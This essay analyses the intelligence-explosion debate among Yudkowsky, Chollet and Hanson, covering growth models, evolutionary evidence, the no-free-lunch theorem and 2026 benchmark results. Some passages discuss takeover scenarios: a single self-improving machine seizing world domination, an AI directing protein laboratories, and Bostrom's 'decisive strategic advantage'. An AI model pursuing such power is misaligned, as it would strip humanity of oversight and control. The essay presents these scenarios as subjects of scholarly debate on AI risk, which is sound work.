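Hanson had argued for something closer to the opposite. Experiments show that people predict their own projects badly when they reason from the details, and do better when they ask how long similar projects took. Psychologists call this the outside view. Hanson applied it to past jumps in growth, such as the arrival of farming and industry, and warned that it is far too easy to invent new abstractions for situations nobody has observed.

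Yudkowsky's reply draws on an argument by the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had found a trade-off between inflation and unemployment while the US Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation. When the Fed let inflation rise to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect the inflation, and the trade-off shifted. Lucas concluded that a pattern may not hold once the conditions that produced it change.

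Moore's law could break in the same way. Human engineers produced the historical curve, so it needn't continue unchanged once the engineers are AIs. Yudkowsky gives a deliberately naive calculation. If researchers of constant speed double the speed of computers every 18 months, then researchers who run on those computers will take 18 months for the first doubling, 9 for the second and 4.5 for the third. The total approaches 36 months, when the speed would become infinite. Yudkowsky doesn't believe that figure, only the qualitative claim that progress should speed up unless chips happen to become much harder to design just when AIs start designing them.

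Lucas's point shows that an old curve may fail, but not how large the change will be. A modeller can also choose convenient curves for "knowledge" and "difficulty" just as easily as convenient historical comparisons. Yudkowsky concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data. He also complains, fairly, that people who take the outside view disagree about what to compare AI with. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson chose farming and industry, and someone online chose past beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which have come true.

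In a draft, Yudkowsky inferred that Hanson thought the returns on better minds were low, because in Hanson's model the number of minds grows but their quality doesn't. Hanson replied that leaving a factor out of a model doesn't mean thinking it negligible. Yudkowsky printed the reply and accepted it, but maintained that the omission still biased Hanson's estimates downwards.

### Did evolution meet diminishing returns?

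Yudkowsky relies most heavily on human evolution. By his rough figures, it took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million to get from there to *Homo sapiens*. If brains had been getting much harder to improve, he argues, the later step should have taken longer.

Yudkowsky himself raises the objection that three names in the fossil record don't mark equal steps in intelligence. He replies in part that brain sizes, tools and campfires seem to have advanced at a steady or slightly rising rate, but he admits that this is hand-waving.

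Yudkowsky's argument from genetics is better. A mutation that gives its bearers an average reproductive advantage of s has roughly a 2s chance of spreading through a whole population of N, and takes about 2·ln(N)/s generations if it does. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes 875 generations, while one with a 0.3% advantage has only a 0.6% chance and takes about 8,750. So if the benefit of each new mutation had fallen steeply, the brain would almost have stopped evolving.

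But the formula measures a mutation's benefit in offspring, while an AI needs gains in thinking. If hominids came to compete mainly by outwitting one another, a tiny mental advantage could bring many more offspring, and evolution could continue quickly even as each mutation improved thinking less and less. Yudkowsky accepts that this could happen where everyone tries to mate with whoever seems cleverest. He thinks only a "baroque" reading of the evidence would show diminishing returns overall. That seems too confident, because he also says that hominids probably competed increasingly with their brains.

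The argument from brain size has a similar gap. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work with 19%, and extra thinking were worth little, the brain should shrink and the body should use the energy elsewhere. Hominid brains grew instead, so Yudkowsky infers that better neural algorithms made extra brain tissue more valuable. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. For example, cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting in total. But brains could also have grown because hominids lived in larger groups, where cleverness was more useful, or because cooking made energy easier to get.

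Yudkowsky draws a modest conclusion from the fact that human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains: he rejects any model in which each cognitive gain requires exponentially more hardware. Whether this follows depends on how the gains are measured. If each doubling of brain size counts as one step, humans are only two steps above chimpanzees, as such a model would allow. But humans have landed on the Moon, and Yudkowsky attributes the difference between the species mostly to better algorithms. If two steps can accompany a difference that large, the need for another doubling to reach the next step does little to support a critic's case.

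Perhaps most of that difference came from a change that can happen only once. People can talk and write, so knowledge accumulates across generations, and a single human brain would never have reached the Moon. Yudkowsky works through several rounds of replies to this objection. He suggests that people may be only 1% of the way past the threshold, because they can't copy whole skills from one brain to another as AIs could, but then notes that the first 1% might have brought most of the benefit. He finds it hard to believe that such a young species has already crossed every important threshold, but he concedes that growth records can't easily settle the matter.

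Even a steady record in evolution might not carry over to engineering. Yudkowsky expects engineers to find the problem easier because they can plan ahead and natural selection can't. Evolution has produced freely rotating wheels, for example, only a handful of times. He would be astonished if engineers who could build a *Homo erectus* then struggled to reach *Homo sapiens*. That is plausible for engineers who follow evolution's route, but AI developers haven't followed it. They had programs writing fluent essays before they had robots as agile as a mouse. He allows in a footnote that a program might match *Homo erectus* on most tasks by methods that don't extend to human tasks.

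### How hard is civilization to beat?

A self-improving AI also has to outdo the people who are already working on AI. Humanity's total brainpower is about 10^26 operations per second, estimated by multiplying seven billion people by their neurons, synapses and firing rates. Yudkowsky argues that hardly any of this goes into AI research. Most people aren't scientists, and scientists sleep, attend to other things, need years of schooling and have to explain their ideas in words. He suspects that a moderately well-funded project could buy enough computing power to match the brainpower that does go into AI research.

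He puts no numbers on most of these losses. If, for illustration, one person in 100,000 works on AI for a quarter of the time, 10^26 falls to 2.5 × 10^20. The fastest supercomputer of 2013 managed about 3 × 10^16, so the other losses would have to reduce the figure by a further factor of several thousand to match it. The largest AI data centres have since reached 2.5 × 10^20, but they are not moderate projects.

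Yudkowsky's most vivid evidence that people combine their efforts badly is a 1999 chess game between Kasparov and a team on the internet. More than 50,000 people took part, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after four months, even though the team had, by Yudkowsky's count, roughly 10,000 times as many synapses. But most of the voters weren't strong players. Yudkowsky also reports in a later footnote that Kasparov had been reading the team's forum during the game, and says this substantially weakens the evidence.

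He says much the same about science. The number of scientists has risen enormously, yet he doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He considers several explanations:

- Problems get harder at about the rate at which fields add researchers.
- Discoveries have to build on one another, so extra people can't speed them up much.
- Scientific institutions waste people, and established scientists resist new ideas until they retire.

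Yudkowsky prefers the institutional explanation, under which a single AI spread over more hardware might avoid the problem. He acknowledges that the sociology of science isn't his field. The choice of explanation matters because, if problems do get harder, the same evidence supports the objection from diminishing returns.

Faster thinking may help more than additional minds, since some discoveries have to come one after another. As a teenager, Yudkowsky asked what would happen to Moore's law once computers did the research. By 2013 he no longer expected faster hardware to be a main cause of an intelligence explosion. He expected better algorithms to matter more, and thought an AI would spread to existing computers rather than wait for new chips.

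Yudkowsky also considers whether fast thinkers would have to wait for slow experiments. He argues that most laboratories must be limited by their researchers, not their equipment, because they close at night. That isn't quite right, because experiments can run overnight unattended. He accepts that astronomers and particle physicists have to queue for equipment. AI research looks more like their fields, since developers keep their chips busy around the clock. He allows that a wait for new instruments could slow an intelligence explosion, as delayed neutrons slow a nuclear chain reaction, but he expects a capable AI to look for the fastest way around the delay.

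### What he left open

Yudkowsky wanted economists to turn these arguments into mathematics. The first step was to write down each person's view as a set of growth curves, along with the historical facts that are supposed to rule out the alternatives. The second was to put all the views into a common format so that people could compare their assumptions. The third was to build a general model that would give more weight to simple curves, adjust the weights to fit history, and calculate what to expect from AI.

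A small version of the first step shows what his evidence can establish. Let I be an AI's ability and W the total effort that has gone into improving it. If the AI does all the work itself, W rises at a rate equal to I. The outcome then depends on how ability responds to total effort:

| As total effort rises, ability rises | Growth when the AI supplies the effort |
|---|---|
| With its logarithm | Ever slower |
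| With its square root | Linear |
| In proportion | Exponential |
| With its square | Hyperbolic |

Logarithmic returns produce the fizzle. Growth continues because the AI keeps working, whereas in Yudkowsky's series it stops, but each new unit of ability eventually takes almost 2.7 times as long as the last. Square-root returns produce the case that Benthall later worked out. Yudkowsky thinks the evolutionary record shows proportional returns or somewhat better, which would make growth exponential or faster. Even if he is right, exponential growth can be slow, so the evolutionary record can't establish that an explosion would take days. For that he needs the separate claim that an AI could reinvest its gains quickly.

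Yudkowsky believed an explosion would happen because he thought history ruled out most regular curves that don't lead to one, but he hadn't yet done the calculations to show this. He expected an early model either to predict an explosion or to be inconclusive. If a model predicted no explosion, he admitted, he would probably look for a mistake in it, though he would try not to hold it to a higher standard.

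Yudkowsky doesn't claim to know in which decade an intelligence explosion might begin, or how much an AI's intelligence would increase with more hardware. He leans towards a local explosion but doesn't rule out a worldwide one. He is also unsure how capable an AI has to be to start the process. He thinks Good's ultraintelligent machine is far more than necessary, because an AI only has to be good at building AI. His median guess is well above a program that only optimises code and well below a fast AI version of von Neumann that can work on many problems at once.

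Yudkowsky also believes that an AI might discover possibilities that people haven't imagined. But he worries that no evidence could refute this argument, and he says the rest of his case should hold without it.

### Who read it?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced Yudkowsky's 93-page technical report in *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released* (April 2013). On LessWrong, Yudkowsky described the report as a compact successor to his 2008 debate with Hanson and said he hoped it would inspire economists to work on the problem. The book that collects the debate reprints the report as chapter 62.

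A critic writing about Good or Kurzweil could easily have missed a long report that never went through a journal. Someone who set out to refute Yudkowsky in particular had less excuse, since the report was free online and was his fullest statement on the speed of self-improvement. Yudkowsky later cited it when arguing against the AI researcher François Chollet.

Detailed responses to its contents are hard to find. Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, criticised "foom", Yudkowsky's informal word for an intelligence explosion. Cannell defined it as a near-future AI rising from the ability of one person to that of a whole civilization in a matter of days or so. This is narrower than the 2013 scenario, which could take months or years, so an argument against the faster version would not refute the slower one.

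*Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a short blog post, appeared two days after the announcement. It quotes the passage in which computing speeds reach infinity after 36 months, and objects that Moore's law never depended on unchanging human engineers, because the engineers' education, machines and software improved over time. The post concludes that an explosion is already under way, as people and machines improve together.

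The post unfairly presents the calculation as a model Yudkowsky proposes. He calls it naive and says in the next paragraph that we might not believe its numbers. He also does not ignore the engineers' tools, since he lists programs that help design chips among the causes of progress. The wider conclusion is about a different subject, technological progress in general.

Still, the objection exposes a flaw in the calculation. In the past, computers got faster while the engineers using them did not, so engineers had more computing power for each hour they worked. If the engineers run on the computers, both speed up together, and the computing power available per hour of the engineers' own time stops growing. Each doubling could then take more than 18 months of that time. But progress should be faster than with human engineers using the same machines, which is the only claim Yudkowsky asked readers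 to accept.

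## Did Chollet and Yudkowsky answer each other?

In 2017 the AI researcher François Chollet published an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Chollet worked at Google and had created Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks. When people attacked the essay, he asked on Twitter whether getting only "braindead arguments and insults" in response confirmed that he was right. Yudkowsky thought he deserved better. That December he answered in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, which quotes the essay passage by passage and responds to each one. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

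Yudkowsky asks only whether Chollet's arguments are valid. He doesn't try to make the whole case for an intelligence explosion, so even a perfect reply to Chollet would leave open whether an explosion is likely.

Chollet fairly describes the theory he criticizes. In his account, a first "seed AI", slightly better than people at solving problems, designs better AIs and soon leaves human intelligence far behind. Yudkowsky accepts this as more or less what he meant when he coined the term in 1998, though he would now speak of "capability gain". By 2017, Yudkowsky's report and Bostrom's book had been out for years, but the passages Yudkowsky quotes from Chollet mention neither. The only example of the theory they give is the film *Transcendence*. Chollet had come across a more careful version of the theory by then. His 2012 essay *The Singularity is not coming* names Kurzweil and Vinge as its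 targets but lists Muehlhauser and Salamon's survey among its references.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Chollet argues that the no-free-lunch theorem proves there is no such thing as general intelligence. According to the theorem, any two problem-solving methods do equally well if you average their results over every possible problem.

For example, suppose someone flips a coin three times and all eight sequences are equally likely. If the first two flips are heads, two sequences remain, one ending in heads and the other in tails, so any rule for predicting the third flip will be right half the time. The same holds after a thousand heads in a row, because a sequence that continues with tails is as likely as one that continues with heads.

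Chollet concludes that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem. He thinks humans are specialised in being human, just as an octopus is specialised in being an octopus.

Yudkowsky replies that our world doesn't contain every possible sequence equally often. He illustrates this with Laplace's rule of succession, which predicts the next flip of a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails:

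P(heads next) = (M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

Before any flips, the rule gives heads a probability of 1/2. After four heads and no tails it gives 5/6, and after 150 heads and 75 tails about 2/3. The rule assumes that the coin has a fixed chance of landing heads, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start.

If the world's coins are like that, someone who follows the rule and always bets on the likelier side will eventually be right 75% of the time, averaged over all the coins. If the world has no patterns and all sequences are equally likely, the same person will be right 50% of the time, as will everyone else, so the rule does no worse than guessing.

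Some methods also handle more kinds of pattern than others. A program that always gives heads a 73% chance is accurate only for a coin with that bias. Laplace's rule can learn any coin's bias, but if the flips keep repeating heads, tails, tails, it only estimates that heads comes up a third of the time, while a person would notice the repetition. Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that no real computer can run, would learn any pattern that a short enough program could generate. So "more general" has a clear meaning in a structured world, and the theorem gives no reason to think that people are as general as a mind can be.

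The argument therefore doesn't contradict anything that Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's arguments depend on. A commenter on LessWrong, in *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, noted that a superintelligent machine would be as helpless as we would be in a purely random universe, but that this doesn't matter because the machine would only have to outperform people in our universe.

Chollet later accepted the point about the theorem. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which proposed a new way to test AI, he explains that "every possible problem" means a uniform spread of problems, and that the tasks that matter in our universe aren't spread that way. He doesn't mention Yudkowsky. He also asks whether human intelligence is universal or only broad enough for the tasks humans face. Either answer is compatible with an intelligence explosion, because to start one, an AI has to beat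 people at AI research, which is a task humans face.

### Does intelligence depend on its surroundings?

Chollet next objects that believers in an explosion picture intelligence as a "brain in jar", which someone could make as clever as they liked regardless of its situation. He doubts that a human brain would survive long in an octopus's body, and he says that children who grow up in the wild never develop human intelligence. He compares improving the brain alone to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more.

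Yudkowsky says that, as far as he knows, no major technical writer on the subject, including himself and Bostrom, has claimed that problem-solving works independently of its environment. He is right about himself and Bostrom. Bostrom's equation includes a term for help from the rest of the world, and one of his reasons for expecting low recalcitrance is that an AI could read a whole library. The AI in Yudkowsky's scenario sends orders to protein laboratories.

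Yudkowsky's report assumes that an AI could make large gains by doing better computer science on machines it already has, so it would need little that is new from outside. Chollet could have contradicted this by showing that each improvement takes a great deal of new experience, but his examples show only that minds need some. Yudkowsky asks what would follow if an AI took three days to learn to use an octopus's body, and very little would. He also reasonably explains the feral children by noting that human children have almost always grown up around other people, so natural selection didn't favor brains that could develop without them. We therefore can't tell from feral children how much of our intelligence is stored in culture.

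Yudkowsky's evidence comes from Go. Human masters learn from a vast store of past games and from stronger players. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, started with no human games, played against itself, and surpassed the best human play within three days. Yudkowsky sees no strong reason why a more general AI couldn't in the same way surpass human understanding of how to reason or do science. He allows that somebody might have a counterargument, but says that, to his knowledge, nobody had yet given one.

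Go gives faster and clearer feedback than biology research does. A program can simulate the game exactly, and every game ends with a clear winner, so AlphaGo Zero could get feedback from as many games as its computing power allowed. A biologist may wait months for the result of one experiment, and has no fixed rules for judging whether it was worth doing. AlphaGo Zero therefore shows that a machine can surpass what people have achieved over centuries and doesn't always have to learn from them, but it can't show how quickly a machine would improve where feedback is slow, expensive or ambiguous.

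Chollet made much the same argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, though he didn't present it as a reply. He says that unlimited training data can produce any level of skill at a task without any general ability. His extreme example is a lookup table that matches each new situation to the most similar one it has stored. With enough examples it could master any video game, but building it would teach us nothing about flexible intelligence. He adds that he knew of no use for AlphaGo or its successor AlphaZero outside board games. DeepMind later used AlphaZero's method to find faster ways to multiply matrices, but it did so by turning the search into a game with an exact score.

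AI research falls somewhere between Go and biology in how easily results can be tested. A computer can automatically check whether a program runs and score a new model, but training a large model takes weeks and a great deal of money. How far AlphaGo Zero supports Yudkowsky's argument depends on how much AI research can be done in small, cheap, automatically scored pieces. Neither Chollet nor Yudkowsky says how much can be done this way.

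### Geniuses and chimpanzees

Chollet argues that if the brain alone determined what people achieve, those with exceptional IQs would solve problems once thought unsolvable and take over the world. They don't, so he expects that a superhuman brain in a human body would achieve about as much as a smart person does now.

Here Chollet is attacking something Yudkowsky needs, since the AI in the 2013 scenario has to turn its lead in problem-solving into physical power. But the evidence covers too small a range, because people differ from one another far less than a machine could differ from all of them. Geniuses don't have brains a hundred times larger than other people's, or ten thousand times faster. Yudkowsky also argues from genetics that they don't have entirely new mental abilities. Suppose an ability depends on ten genes, and half the population carries each one. Only about one person in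 a thousand would have all ten, which is too few for natural selection to favour the combination much. Complex abilities therefore have to be nearly universal in a species.

Yudkowsky also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who answered Chollet by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. All three solved problems that had defeated everyone else, but none of them took over the world, so Aaronson answered only half of what Chollet said.

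Yudkowsky repeatedly asks why Chollet's arguments don't also rule out the gap between chimpanzees and people. Even the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets, yet people have walked on the Moon. Chollet partly answers this by saying that a smart human raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape", and the Moon landings did depend on thousands of years of accumulated knowledge. But a chimpanzee raised among people doesn't learn engineering. Brains affect how much a creature can learn from the culture around it, so a better brain than ours might learn more from the same libraries. To rule that out, Chollet would need to show that people already get nearly everything from their surroundings that any mind could. He says that our environment is now the bottleneck, but the comparison between people doesn't establish that.

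The computer scientist Boaz Barak took a position between the two. He agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone has rarely given anyone great influence, and mentioned the sad life of the prodigy William James Sidis. But he thought that simulating average humans in larger numbers and at higher speed would accelerate scientific discovery. Barak thus conceded a good deal to Yudkowsky, whose argument doesn't require a lone genius if many fast workers would do.

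Barak is less accurate about what he is criticising. He says people fear an explosion partly because they think AI will become conscious and treat us as we treated the Neanderthals, but Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments about speed don't depend on consciousness. Barak did admit at the start that he didn't know much about the subject.

### Civilization as the self-improving system

Chollet says that no single person could build an AI more intelligent than people, but that civilization will do it over a long time, with the help of books, computers and the internet. He infers that a superhuman AI would be no more able than any of us to build something greater than itself. In his view, it would join a loop of improvement that has been running for a long time, and better brains would not "qualitatively affect it".

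Chollet's claim contradicts the idea of a crossover, the point at which an AI does most of the work of improving itself, which is central to the case for an intelligence explosion. But Chollet needs a reason to think that an AI would have a single person's limits, because a company can copy a program a million times or run it faster, and nobody can do that with a person.

Yudkowsky tries to supply the premise missing from Chollet's argument, which is that if civilization makes a serious effort at any problem, no single agent can get much further alone. He says that Deep Blue and AlphaGo Zero prove this false, and asks why building AI would be an exception. The question is fair, but he makes Chollet's position easier to refute by applying the premise to every problem, which Chollet doesn't do in any passage Yudkowsky quotes. Deep Blue also didn't succeed alone, since civilization built it.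 Chollet could have replied that chess needs one skill and a board, while AI research needs many skills, chip factories and power stations.

Yudkowsky argues that people combine their efforts badly, and he reuses the example of Kasparov beating thousands of internet players in a single chess game. He leaves out his 2013 footnote about Kasparov reading the other team's forum. Anyone who read only the reply would think the example was stronger than Yudkowsky himself had judged it to be.

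Yudkowsky is more persuasive in answering Chollet's claim that our brains were "never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. He guesses that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but had to use ordinary computers, progress might speed up by a factor of 50. He thinks that giving today's researchers processors a thousand times faster would speed it up by a factor of five at most. He doesn't derive either number, but if faster thinking sped up progress even threefold, brains would have been a significant bottleneck.

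Yudkowsky compares Chollet's point that a self-improving loop is already running to arguing that a supernova would be harmless because we already live with hydrogen bombs. Feedback loops run at very different speeds. Civilization improves itself over decades, while a nuclear explosion takes less than a thousandth of a second, so we can't infer from civilization how fast a loop inside a computer would run. This doesn't show that such a loop would be fast, and Yudkowsky refers readers back to his report for that argument.

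### Is progress linear?

Chollet's last argument is the most important because it is about the returns on self-improvement. He argues that when one part of a system improves, another becomes the bottleneck, so self-improving systems make linear progress or follow an S-shaped curve that levels off. His main example is science, which uses ever more people and equipment but, he says, advances no faster than it did a century ago.

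Chollet's broadest claim was that no complex real-world system grows by a constant factor at each step. Yudkowsky replies that a graph of world GDP falsifies this "on almost any timescale", and the world economy has grown roughly that way for long periods. Chollet also lists personal investing among his examples of self-improvement, although compound interest is the standard case of exponential growth. Yudkowsky adds that people often find ways around bottlenecks, which is why the economy has kept growing instead of running out of wheat in 1200.

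But when Chollet said that science is linear, he meant the impact of discoveries on our understanding of the world, not GDP. He says so explicitly in *The Singularity is not coming*, where he accepts that the numbers of scientists and papers have grown exponentially, but says that we still didn't "get" physics 50 times better in 1990 than in 1940. Yudkowsky could have checked this, because one of the passages he quotes refers readers to that essay by name. GDP also does little to help Yudkowsky's case. The world economy takes decades to double, which looks like what he calls "intelligence combustion", where growth speeds up gradually, and nothing like an explosion.

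Yudkowsky "broadly" agrees with Chollet's main piece of evidence, the claim about science itself, as far as recent history goes. But he blames human bureaucracies "shooting themselves in the foot", and wouldn't expect the same trouble inside a single AI. He gives no argument for this, saying that it would take a much longer discussion. In 2013 he had at least listed the rival explanation that problems get harder as a field grows. If that explanation is right, an AI would face the same difficulty. Barak rejects Chollet's evidence. He thinks science has been accelerating, because discoveries lead to better tools, such as computer simulations, which lead to more discoveries.

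Nobody has a unit for progress, so it is hard to say who is right. In a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Chollet cites work by the physicist Michael Nielsen, who had experts rate the significance of past discoveries. The ratings were roughly flat over time, which Chollet takes as proof of linear progress. But an expert may well judge a discovery by how much it added relative to what people already knew. If every decade's discoveries doubled our knowledge, the experts might rate every decade the same even though knowledge was growing exponentially.

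### Chollet's 2012 model

Chollet's 2012 essay also contains a mathematical model, which Yudkowsky doesn't discuss. It starts with a new field that has 100 possible discoveries. Each has a random impact and takes a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time, and each picks the discoveries that give the most total impact for 100 units of effort. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher achieves an impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet calls this an exponential decline, and concludes that exponentially growing resources produce only linear progress.

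He then imagines an AI that does research on AI. Each discovery speeds up its later work but is worth less than the last by a constant factor. If the factor is two, the discoveries are worth 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and the total never reaches 2. The AI's speed levels off while the value of each new discovery shrinks towards zero, so its progress stalls.

In 2013, Yudkowsky asked readers to send him a source for a fizzle close to this one. Chollet had posted this essay the previous August.

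The trouble is that Chollet's simulation doesn't produce an exponential decline. In an exponential decline each figure would be the same fraction of the one before, but 310 is 39% of 801 and 246 is 79% of 310. The totals fit a different pattern:

| Researchers so far | Total impact in Chollet's simulation | Total if impact grows with the square root of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 801 | 801 |
| 2 | 1,111 | 1,133 |
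| 3 | 1,357 | 1,387 |

The square root follows from his assumptions. Researchers take the discoveries with the best ratio of impact to effort first. If c is the lowest ratio they have accepted so far, then because impact and effort are spread evenly, the effort spent is proportional to 1/c² and the impact gained to 1/c, so impact grows with the square root of effort. This holds until c falls to 1, when researchers have collected two-thirds of the field's total impact.

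That changes both of his conclusions. By his figure, the number of scientists grew tenfold in 50 years during the twentieth century. If the effort going into a field grows that fast, total impact grows about 3.2-fold in the same time, which is slower exponential growth rather than linear growth. If an AI supplies all the effort itself, and its ability is proportional to the impact it has accumulated, its ability rises at a steady rate until most of the field is used up. Benthall's equation gives the same result in the long run.

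None of this saves the argument for an intelligence explosion, because steady growth isn't explosive unless it starts out very fast, and any field with a finite number of discoveries eventually runs out of them. Chollet says the number of discoveries doesn't matter because it changes only the scale of the graph. But the scale determines whether progress stops near human level or far above it. Near the end of the calculation, he admits that an AI's progress could be exponential at the start if there are enough big discoveries to make.

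### What Chollet said afterwards

Chollet doesn't seem to have answered Yudkowsky by name. The podcast is his fullest restatement of the 2017 essay, and it is more moderate. He called an intelligence explosion impossible in the essay's title, but in the podcast he says self-improvement is "absolutely a real thing" and an explosion of ability in one specific area is probably possible to some extent. He also says he isn't trying to prove anything, only to question a dominant story.

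Chollet still thinks science is the best model for a self-improving AI. As researchers make progress, newcomers have more to learn, teams spend more time coordinating and experiments cost more, which he calls "exponential friction". He compares such an AI to a device that accelerates in proportion to its own acceleration. Air resistance would limit its speed, and without air something else would, such as the speed of light. Yudkowsky had already answered this kind of argument in 2017, when he granted that physics limits every mind but pointed out that a limit can be very high. The same reply applies to Chollet's device, which could become very fast before it neared the speed of light.

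Chollet also said he gets a lot of pushback because many people hold the explosion as a belief system, so questioning it is almost like telling them God doesn't exist. That may be true of some of his critics, but it doesn't describe a reply that went through his essay and gave reasons. The host suggested that most people who had actually built AI would agree with Chollet. That looks less true now. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, have warned that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion.

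### His own tests in 2026

In his 2019 paper, Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. To measure it, he created the ARC tests, puzzles that people find easy but can't prepare for. He never treated a pass as proof of much. In a 2025 remark quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, he described the first ARC test as the most basic possible assessment of its kind. In a talk covered in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he argued that simply making models larger would no longer lead to general intelligence, and that the field was moving towards systems that adapt to new problems.

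The scores have since risen quickly. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the top competition score on the second test rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. The third test puts an AI into small game-like worlds without telling it the rules or the goal. According to the paper that introduced it, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), an AI beats the test when it needs no more actions than people do in worlds it has never seen. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

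In 2017 Chollet supported his claim that all intelligence is specialised by pointing to AI systems that could only play Go or label pictures. That evidence no longer holds, because a model that writes software and essays has now also passed the hardest of his tests, which were meant to be impossible to pass through memorised skill.

Another of Chollet's claims, that a system's capability depends on what surrounds it, has held up better. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 98.6% when the software around it also preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. Models like this have no body, which counts against part of his argument, but they learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which fits what he said about culture.

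Success at puzzles may not carry over to research. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the ARC tests could end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, called the result impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but he expected the model to do best where a computer can check the answers and to have trouble with open-ended tasks, the same doubt that AlphaGo Zero raised in 2017.

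AI research provides more direct evidence. Chollet had said that an AI could no more build a better AI than one person could. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. People still do much of the rest. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) notes that they choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing, so for now AI is speeding up research that still depends on human institutions, as Chollet said it would.

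## Did Hanson's objection about a single project get an answer?

Chollet thought a self-improving AI would join a loop that civilization already runs. Robin Hanson had raised a similar objection nine years earlier, though he granted his opponents far more. He expects machines to eventually outdo people at almost every mental task, and he accepts that economic growth might then speed up enormously. But he doesn't believe one small project could outgrow everybody else.

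In a 2014 review of *Superintelligence* on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes a "local explosion", in which a single machine is built with a tiny fraction of the world's resources. At first it is usually worse than one person with ordinary tools, but a few weeks later it can easily take over the world. If growth sped up everywhere at once, no single machine or owner would get that chance.

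### Why one project would struggle

Hanson uses "intelligence" to mean being good at many mental tasks on average. Brains do these tasks with many specialised modules, and computers do them with software libraries that programmers have built up over decades. A machine that was good at everything would need thousands of good modules, so improving one part would not make it better at everything.

People who improve software usually sell it, which funds their next project and lets the buyers benefit too. A project that kept its improvements secret would stop others from building on them but would give up the income.

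Hanson also doubts that a clever overall design would give anyone a large lead. He worked as an AI researcher for nine years, until about 1994, and never saw one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another. He found that getting many details right mattered more. He also thinks most progress in software has had to wait for cheaper hardware.

His best argument is that better software helps programmers write better software outside the project as well as inside it. If this feedback is nearly as strong outside, the whole world speeds up and the project gains little advantage. Bostrom and Yudkowsky could accept this and still predict an intelligence explosion, but they would have to give up their reason for expecting it to happen within a single project.

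Hanson makes an exception for emulations of human brains. An emulation that almost works isn't much use, so he can imagine a sudden gain when somebody gets one working.

### The 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008 on a blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts. Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which owns a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. By his count, at most three such bursts of mutual improvement in human history had changed the growth rate of the world economy.

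Yudkowsky answered that the company would need something on the scale of the invention of brains. He thought farming, which was on Hanson's list, set the standard too low.

Hanson then gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. Six years later, his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. He had a long head start with the most powerful invention of the century, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson doubts that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because good tools also depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who make and use the tools.

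Yudkowsky asked how Engelbart's case differed from those in which a takeover had worked, such as the rise of human brains. His explanation was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work, and he later titled a post "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". The distinction is fair because Engelbart's tools helped his engineers but didn't replace them. Engelbart's failure shows that a head start in self-improving tools isn't enough for a takeover, but it can't show what would happen if the tools did the engineering.

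The most useful exchange concerned Hanson's list of factors that determine how far the best competitor in any field gets ahead of the others. The gap grows if earlier wins make later ones easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks if competitors can copy one another, if they share standards, or if they need one another's products.

Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and added several, including recursivity and how much the competitors' system designs differ. Hanson added many of these to his list. He also granted that some innovations had spread extremely unevenly, since one form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of its rivals. He thought farming and industry had spread more evenly because information had become easier to copy. They agreed on which factors to consider, but Hanson still saw no reason why success should build on itself more for an AI than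 for a team of people with good tools.

### Did Bostrom "hardly mention" the issue?

Hanson writes that Bostrom "hardly mentions the issue in his 300 pages". If the issue is whether one project could get far ahead of the rest, this is false, because Bostrom spends his whole fifth chapter on it. He asks whether the leading project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination.

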